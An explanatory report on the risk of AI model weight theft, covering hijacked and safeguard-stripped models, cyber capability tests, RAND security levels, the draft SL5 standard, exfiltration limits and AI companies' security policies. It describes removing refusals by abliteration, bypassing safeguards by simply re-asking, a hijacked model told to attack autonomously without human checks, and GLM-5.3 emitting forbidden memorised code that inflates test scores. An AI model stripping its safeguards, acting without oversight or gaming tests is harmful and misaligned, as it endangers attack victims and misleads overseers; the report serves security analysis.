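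Some criminals already hijack other people's AI models to avoid being watched. In the summer of 2026, Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack program sent it a full set of instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the instructions told the model to find targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Using a stranger's model let the criminals pass on the cost, stay anonymous and avoid bans. But they had to keep the stranger from noticing and trick the model into cooperating, and a thief with the weights and enough chips would not have to do either.

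The safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove or bypass. Abliteration removes them by finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing a request and taking it out of the weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's researchers did this to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, it refused less but could still do most of its normal work. Attackers often don't need to change the weights at all. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the tests, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to stress the difference, but the UK's AI Security Institute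 (AISI) also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier Chinese models. When one of them occasionally refused, the testers simply asked again.

### What unprotected models can do

Developers' statements give some idea of what a thief would gain. In its June 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

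The evidence on hacking is more concrete. Fasano and colleagues tested a smaller version of GLM-5.3 by giving it public information about two known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser. The model combined the flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

The security company Irregular gave the full GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In another test, the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in publicly available code. Code remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This broke no rules, but some high scores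 may therefore overstate how well a model would do on software it has never seen. The article's title refers to separate tests, in which the model repeatedly output remembered code even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

The tests also leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. AISI's practice networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint said that many of the AI-written attack programs researchers had found in real use weren't very good, according to the company's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

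Criminals have also taken an interest in AI models. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported that an AI agent had operated ransomware that targeted trained models on company networks. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI to fend off autonomous* (2026) explains that models make good targets for ransom because they are expensive to train and the owner may have no backup. A gang that copied a model before encrypting it could also run it or sell it.

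### How much harm a theft adds

A theft adds only the harm that would not have happened without it. If an open-weight model as capable as the stolen one comes out five months after the theft, the theft has added five months of risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that a gang with an unprotected copy of a leading model has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a disaster. If the gang steals the model five months before an equally capable one is published, the theft adds a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. If it steals the model two months before, the added risk is about 2 percent. If nobody ever publishes an equally capable model, the added risk keeps growing, and after five years it reaches 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. The real figure would be lower because defences would improve in that time, but the difference would still be very large.

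So theft matters most when others are withholding dangerous models. If governments or companies agreed not to publish models above some level of danger, a stolen copy would be the only one criminals had. Developers have shown limited restraint so far. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and delayed publishing its weights by two weeks for more testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026).

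The extra risk also depends on who gets the copy. Commey assumes that a group obtains a substitute for the leaked model at a constant rate of λ a year, so the probability that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, 39 percent of them would still have no substitute after a year. A small-time criminal with no other route has a rate close to zero and would almost certainly still lack one. The leaked model therefore adds more to what the small-time criminal can do, provided that he can run it. If the thief publishes the model, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's tools, thousands of people gain at once rather than only the thief.

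### How long the extra months last

Most estimates put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. For hacking in particular, the answer varies with the task.

| Test | Who reported the scores | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software (CyberGym) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Finding planted flaws in new web applications | A Security | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93%; GLM-5.3: 86% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |
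| Complete attacks on Chrome's code engine, 410 attempts | Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Progress towards such attacks (ExploitBench) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attacks developed within six hours (ExploitGym) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | Irregular | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

Z.ai's scores come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, which reports that the two models did not take identical tests.

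Open-weight models are about as good as closed ones at finding software flaws, so a stolen model might give a thief very little extra there. A Security, an Israeli company, tested this on web applications it had built for the purpose, so the models could not have remembered the code. But it compared Chinese models only with models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* warns that the results don't mean the Chinese models are better in general.

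The gap is wider for turning a flaw into an attack. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April, between four and five months after that model's announcement. It was still well behind Mythos 5, which came out in June. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the overall lag on hacking at about four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for the earlier GLM-5.2 at four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Theft would therefore save the most time for someone who wants to carry out long attacks without human help.

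Those months are valuable to defenders too. With early access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Commey notes that such a head start works only if defenders finish before attackers get an equivalent model and before anyone releases one publicly. Suppose repairs take three months on average, an attacker takes a year on average to get an equivalent model by means other than theft, and a comparable open-weight model appears after five months. If repairs and the attacker's acquisition each happen at a constant rate, as Commey assumes, the probability that defenders finish first is 4/5 × (1 − e^(−5 × 5/12)), or about 70 percent. If the attacker can also use theft, which takes six months on average, the probability falls to 4/7 × (1 − e^(−7 × 5/12)), or about 54 percent.

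Users also have to install a repair after it is published. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and NotPetya more than three, because many people had not installed the update. An attacker who collects flaws during the extra months could keep using some of them long after an equivalent model is free to download.

One advantage of open release over theft is that defenders get the model too. Fortune reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 log entries, after safeguards on American models had interfered with the work. A stolen copy helps only the thief and the thief's customers. A model may therefore be more dangerous when only a criminal has it than when everyone does.

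### A cult with money and scientists

Hackers can do billions of dollars of damage, but the worst fears about theft are of terrorists spreading disease. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known private group to have tried to kill large numbers of people with germs. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and, by some estimates, assets of up to $1 billion. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had been a graduate student in biology at Kyoto University.

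The cult began with botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. In 1990 members drove in and around Tokyo spraying what they had made, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In the summer of 1993 they sprayed a liquid containing anthrax from the roof of their building in the city. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again nobody is known to have fallen ill. American scientists later found that a sample matched a strain used to vaccinate animals, which is essentially harmless to people. The liquid also contained too few spores, and the sprayer worked badly.

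Aum did much better with chemistry. Its chemists made the nerve agent sarin, and members released it in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. In March 1995 they punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands, even though the cult had made the sarin in a hurry and it was impure.

Aum had money and trained scientists, but these were evidently not enough to make a biological weapon. The cult's failures fit Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of weapons programmes, which stressed tacit knowledge and good management. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, had the dangerous strain and the decades of practice that Aum lacked. Stolen documents would have given the cult neither. It might have learned from them that it was using the wrong strain, but it would still have had to obtain another.

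Even if Aum had succeeded, it would probably have caused a local disaster rather than a worldwide one, because neither anthrax nor botulism normally spreads from person to person. A pandemic would require a contagious germ, and the cult never got far with one. Members travelled to Zaire in 1992, apparently hoping to find Ebola, but there is no evidence that they brought any back.

AI might have helped with some of these failures. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models outperform experts at working out why an experiment has failed, so such a model might have spotted problems that Endo missed. The trial in which AI gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory is weak evidence about such a group, because Endo had years of training and could have made better use of the advice. But the cult's leaders kept going for years without properly checking whether their products worked,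 so they might not have asked an AI model for help.

Aum is also a single case from the early 1990s. Laboratory equipment has improved since then, and a smaller group with one very good biologist might succeed where a rich cult failed. That group might not need a stolen model, because it could use an open-weight one. AISI warns that its hacking results don't apply to other abilities, so they can't be used to estimate how many months of biological help a theft would add.

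## What it takes to stop each kind of attacker

Keeping out amateurs takes far less protection than keeping out the world's best intelligence services. RAND therefore matched each of its five grades of attacker (OC1 to OC5) with a security level for model weights (SL1 to SL5), and listed the minimum measures a company would probably need at each level. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

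| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A second login step besides the password, regular software updates, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers (OC2) | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, central storage for encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few copies of the weights, access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
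| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

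RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Such a company may keep out a capable hacker but lose its model weights to a disgruntled employee.

The upper levels need more layers because a state may hold dozens of zero-days and can use several in one attack. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer. Two layers reduce the chance of success to 1 percent, four to one in 10,000 and eight to one in 100 million. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If all eight run on the same operating system, a single flaw may open several of them, and an administrator with access to every layer doesn't need to break through any of them.

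A company also can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. If someone leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal that copy without getting through the eight layers of security around the original.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered a limit that low unnecessary or unworkable.

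### How the main measures work

Each copy of the weights is another target, so a company first reduces the number of copies and then the number of people who can access them. Most engineers need to use a model but not to read its weights, so the company can make them work through software that runs the model and returns only the result. Someone who steals an engineer's password can then misuse the model but can't simply download the weights.

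Two-person approval stops a bribed or careless employee from releasing the weights alone. The company can enforce it by splitting the key that decrypts the weights. A computer generates a random string of bits as long as the key and gives it to one employee. It then compares the key with the string, writes 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, and gives the result to a second employee. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but the two together restore it. Two employees can still conspire, so organisations may rotate the pairs.

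Vetting is meant to find people who might sell secrets or give in to pressure. A background check covers only the past, so SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, which looks for warning signs while people work at the company.

An isolated network has no connection to outside networks, so an attacker needs someone or something to carry data in or out. The attack on Iran's enrichment plant showed that malicious software can get in this way. Computers also give off faint radio signals that a nearby receiver can pick up, so the most secure rooms have metal shielding, and staff leave their phones outside.

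Encryption protects weights on a disk or in a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this:

1. The chip uses a secret key from the factory to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software.
2. The owner of the weights sends the decryption key only to a chip that passes this check.
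3. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read.
4. The chip encrypts its results before they leave the protected area.

An administrator with full control of the computer would then see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step in protecting weights, though the technology was not ready for routine use in 2024. It still needed work in 2026, when the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the field's unfinished tasks and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

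These protections fail if someone tampers with the chip before it arrives. At SL3 a company keeps an inventory of its software and expects suppliers to be as secure as it is. At SL5 it builds critical components itself or buys them from a few extremely reliable sources. Buyers can also X-ray equipment, test samples and check where parts came from, but few companies could inspect every transistor in a modern chip.

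### The draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what it would take, written for a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force. By 2028 or 2029, the group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Contributors included senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

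In this design, the company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights are stored in closed-off parts of that network called weight enclaves, each inside a single facility. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Other experiments, including those that AI models write and run themselves, run elsewhere on the network.

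The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. The racks that hold the weights must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

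RAND's version of SL5 let a company keep models online for its customers. The draft standard has no such exception, because Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies close to automating their own AI research. They expect the most capable models to become more valuable for that research than as products. A company could still sell access to the same model from another network, but the standard would not protect that copy.

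No company could buy everything the draft standard requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, whereas the standard requires the AI chip to do this itself. Nvidia's security design also doesn't cover physical attacks on the chip. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Customers have to request new security features while a chip is still being designed, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will ask too late.

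No one knows how to recognise malicious data reliably. A model in an isolated network still needs text, code and other material from outside, and an attacker could hide something in it that makes the model misbehave. The draft requires companies to hold all incoming data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues say that these defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs.

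Staff vetting may also be inadequate. The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity and bases its background questionnaire on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But it could use only records that a private employer can lawfully obtain. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to vet foreign staff to the same standard, and they think companies may need the government's help.

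They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can resist a leading state, even with two encryption devices. Enclaves in different buildings therefore may not connect directly, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. This could make training one model across several sites impractical, since the chips normally exchange data constantly.

The company's own security chief or site manager would certify that a building met the rules. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. An executive under pressure to open a data centre on time has a reason to be lenient.

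### Limits on outgoing data

A weight enclave also has a physical limit on how much data can leave it. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit a second, an attacker could copy out the whole model in about 4.4 hours. At 1 gigabyte a day, it would take about 5.5 years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Compression can shorten these times, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns.

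A limit on how much data can leave a data centre doesn't depend on spotting the attacker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. But the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs its users need. A small model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes and could be stolen in 20 days at 1 gigabyte a day.

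A public service has to send out far more data than a research team does. If 100 million customers each receive 1,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the service sends out 600 gigabytes a day. A limit high enough for this traffic would in theory let a thief send out the 2-terabyte model in just over three days. Customers would notice if stolen data replaced all their answers, but a thief who could hide it in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 11 months. That delay would remove much of the benefit of the theft, because by then an open-weight model would probably be just as good.

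Companies can make hiding data harder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends sending a message out only if it answers an incoming request. It notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping customers from using the most capable model directly. A weaker model would write the replies, and the stronger model would only give very short answers to the weaker model's questions. The company could then set a much tighter limit on the stronger model's outgoing data.

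RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on the use. A team that needs a few reports a day can accept a very low limit, but a popular chatbot can't.

### Why ideas need different protection

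Limits on outgoing data do little to protect ideas, which can leak in a short document or a conversation. To protect algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which gives each person access only to the information they need for their work.

Dividing secrets among employees limits the damage from a leak. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and ten important insights, and each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking what they know in a given year. If everyone knows everything, the chance that at least one person leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and that person could reveal all ten insights. If the company splits its staff into ten groups of 100 and tells each group a different insight, the chance of losing any particular insight falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. The chance of at least one leak is still about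 63 percent, but each leaker can reveal only one insight.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for insights, to be added to the measures that protect model weights. They illustrate the lower levels with an invented company whose training team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the method depends on the choice of data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company has secure logins but lets every employee read every team's files, so one stolen password can expose the method.

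At level 2 the researcher asks her manager, and the training team sends her a summary of the part she needs. No software enforces the division, so it depends on people's judgement. At level 3 the company gives each compartment a codename, keeps a list of who may access it and logs every transfer. An intruder in the data team's systems would find the summary but not the method, and unusual requests to other compartments would trigger an alert.

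At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks copies of sensitive files and blocks them from unapproved places. The company may give people slightly different versions of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. At level 5, people with access to the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them. They don't work remotely, their travel is restricted, and they may have to live on site.

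Compartmentalisation is difficult because good research often combines ideas from several teams. During the wartime bomb project, General Groves wanted strict compartmentalisation, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss the work more freely. This helped them solve hard problems such as implosion, but it also let Klaus Fuchs learn a great deal beyond his own calculations.

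The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that compartmentalisation was essential but disagreed about how far to take the other measures. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered shielded rooms and soundproofing necessary against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. A company can protect different secrets at different levels, for example its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

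### How governments protect nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, makes nearly all information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them secret from the moment it exists. No official has to classify the information first, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. In principle, this "classified from birth" rule applies even to a private citizen who works out a weapon design from library books.

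The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had never had a security clearance and had pieced the idea together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed similar information. The higher courts never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

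Employees can see a nuclear weapons secret only if they have a clearance and a reason to know that particular secret. People who work directly with weapons or large amounts of bomb material must also join a reliability programme. At the US Department of Energy, this involves a yearly review by supervisors and medical staff, and random drug and alcohol tests. Such a programme can detect changes in an employee that a single background check would miss.

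An AI company has much weaker legal powers. It can dismiss or sue an employee who reveals a training method, and prosecutors can bring a trade-secret case, but the method isn't a state secret. The company also can't stop a university from discovering and publishing the same idea.

### How laboratories protect germs and data

The US select-agent rules cover several dozen dangerous germs and toxins. Congress first ordered controls on transfers in 1996, the year after Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria by post. It extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories now have to register and keep inventories, and the FBI checks each person who wants access. Anyone who works with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, must also pass suitability checks, both before they start and while they work there.

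These rules protect germs and some genetic material but not information. A scientist may need FBI approval to access a stored virus, but the rules don't stop her from publishing its genetic sequence.

In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tried a way to restrict hazardous data without withholding it from everyone. They used AI tools to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, producing versions that had different sequences but might still work. In tests, the software that DNA manufacturers use to recognise dangerous orders missed many of these versions. After the researchers and the software's developers improved it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

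Publishing every sequence would have helped other researchers check the result, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to get past the software. The researchers therefore gave the sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. People who want to see the data must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. This system still depends on the reviewers' judgement, and an approved researcher could leak the data.

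In 2026 a group that included researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed a more general system of biosecurity data levels, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small share, such as new measurements of which genetic changes help a virus spread between people. The group worried that someone could use such data to train AI models to design more dangerous viruses.

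The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. But other researchers recovered some of the missing ability by training it further on published virus sequences. Data controls are therefore most promising for unpublished results.

### Where strict rules failed

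In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collect cases in which insiders defeated strong protection. They warn organisations against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will find every threat, or that insiders won't conspire. A rule requiring two guards to be present would not have saved Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, because two of her own bodyguards murdered her in 1984.

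Colleagues may also see warning signs and do nothing. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, made extremist remarks that worried people around him, but his superiors gave him good evaluations and promoted him. He killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had written to a colleague in 2000 about his paranoid and delusional thoughts, yet he kept his access to anthrax.

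Insiders also know how the protection works. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time. The plant expected to lose a small share of its material during processing, and he kept his thefts within that allowance. The police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen something else. An AI company that limits outgoing data could lose its model weights in the same way if an insider knew how much unexplained traffic the security team ignored.

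Rules also achieve little if people get round them. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen the plans for a mock attack before it was used to test them. Their good performance was therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a real attack. Self-certification under the draft SL5 standard could fail for similar reasons, unless outsiders test the defences without warning.

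Bunn and Sagan chose cases because something had gone wrong, so their guide can't show how often strict protection works. Nobody can count the people who decided not to steal because they expected to be caught. The cases do suggest that an organisation should not rely on one measure, particularly vetting, and should plan for an insider succeeding. For example, an AI company that quickly discovers the theft of a model can still warn others who might be attacked with it.

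## What AI companies promise and what laws require

No law requires an AI company to meet a particular RAND security level. The leading companies decide for themselves how well to protect their models, and they publish policies on when they will add protection. Laws in Europe and some US states mostly require a company to write such a policy and follow it.

### What five companies promised in 2025

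In most of the policies, the company promises to guard a model better if the model gains a certain dangerous ability. The companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company | Version | Attackers it aimed to stop | What triggers the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who are not specifically targeting the company | A model that helps people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, or that can do a junior AI researcher's job |
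| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | From individual professional hackers (SL2) to most state operations (SL4) | Dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking (SL2); speeding up or automating AI research (SL3 and SL4) |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | No particular grade of attacker; the policy mainly lists security practices | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement |
| Meta | February 2025 | No particular grade of attacker | A high or critical risk that the model would enable catastrophic attacks |
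| xAI | August 2025 | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | None; xAI said its security already met this standard |

Of the five, only Google DeepMind tied its protection to RAND's levels, and it presented them as recommendations for the whole industry. It said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Meta promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. OpenAI kept the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable protection.

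At all five companies, executives or the board decide whether the security is good enough. Some policies provide for outside audits or tests, but none lets an outsider stop a company from training or releasing a model because thieves could steal it.

### Whom Anthropic's 2025 policy left out

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was unusually specific about which attackers it covered. Its third safety level, ASL-3, required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new hacking methods or a compromised employee, and about ten private groups with state-level resources.

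The same version narrowed the promise about insiders. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From 14 May 2025 it excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covered attempted theft by an office worker without such access, but not by an engineer who worked with those systems. Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect later that month.

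Anthropic explained the change in the changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company was mainly worried that many people would use an unprotected model to make weapons. It thought a trick that defeated the model's safeguards for everyone was more likely to lead to this than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought they added little to the risk. This reasoning works if a thief keeps the model, but it is weaker if the thief publishes it, because a single leak would give everyone an unprotected copy.

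Despite the exclusion, Anthropic planned some safeguards against these insiders. Under plans from October 2024, listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), more than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and access would be temporary. The company also planned to use fake model weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. But it described these plans as non-binding.

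Anthropic had dropped a different promise in October 2024, when it removed protection against distillation from its basic security standard, ASL-2. It thought the models covered by that standard were not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter. Within two years it was accusing Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale.

### How the promises changed in 2026

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it, even with temporary measures. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. The company expected more dangerous models to need a fourth level, ASL-4, which would protect weights against states. A footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection.

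In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system. In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also thought one company might be unable to provide the strongest protection alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". It separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, rather than define the higher levels in a way that would be easy to meet.

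The difference is large for the most dangerous models, as a comparison with the July 2026 version shows.

| What the model can do | Security in the May 2025 policy | Anthropic's own plan in July 2026 | Its advice to the industry in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
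| Help expert teams develop worse weapons | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 | Security research projects, full records of AI development and AI monitoring of those records | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic also changed how it defines these abilities, so the rows do not match exactly. But in 2025 it required protection against states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. By July 2026 it only recommended this protection, and said it could not commit to following that recommendation on its own.

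Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on every developer, and that if it paused while careless companies continued, it would lose influence and they would set the pace. This argument is reasonable when applied to releasing a model, because a rival may soon offer something similar, but it is less convincing when applied to theft. A company that secures its weights makes its own models harder to steal, whatever other companies do. Security still takes money and time, which is a disadvantage in a race, and a thief may turn to a less protected company.

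GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that Anthropic had committed in earlier versions of the policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The newer policy promises delay in narrower circumstances. One such case is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

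Theft could end this promise, because if a rival stole the model and could run it, Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and would be free to continue. A second promise, to match competitors' precautions, applies only if all competitors with such models have strong precautions, and a company that relied on stolen weights probably would not. Anthropic says it would still consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to. Under this policy, a smaller lead could therefore mean less caution, which is similar to what models of AI races predict.

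### Goals instead of commitments

Anthropic now sets out its detailed security plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It publishes its own account of whether it has met them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the scaling policy itself now contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

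In the October 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic removed some details from the public list to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether the company has chosen easy improvements or how many it has made. The deadline may also be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time that happens, but the deadline for this one is several months after early 2027.

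Two research projects are more ambitious. In the first, Anthropic built prototypes of isolated computing environments to learn how much they would slow down its researchers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had concentrated on computing and had not built matching physical protection. In the second project, a prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could expose tampering or outputs altered to carry hidden data.

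Anthropic also says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No honest company could guarantee more, since attackers change their methods. But readers cannot tell from Anthropic's goals whether it could stop a state attacker this year.

### Who checks Anthropic

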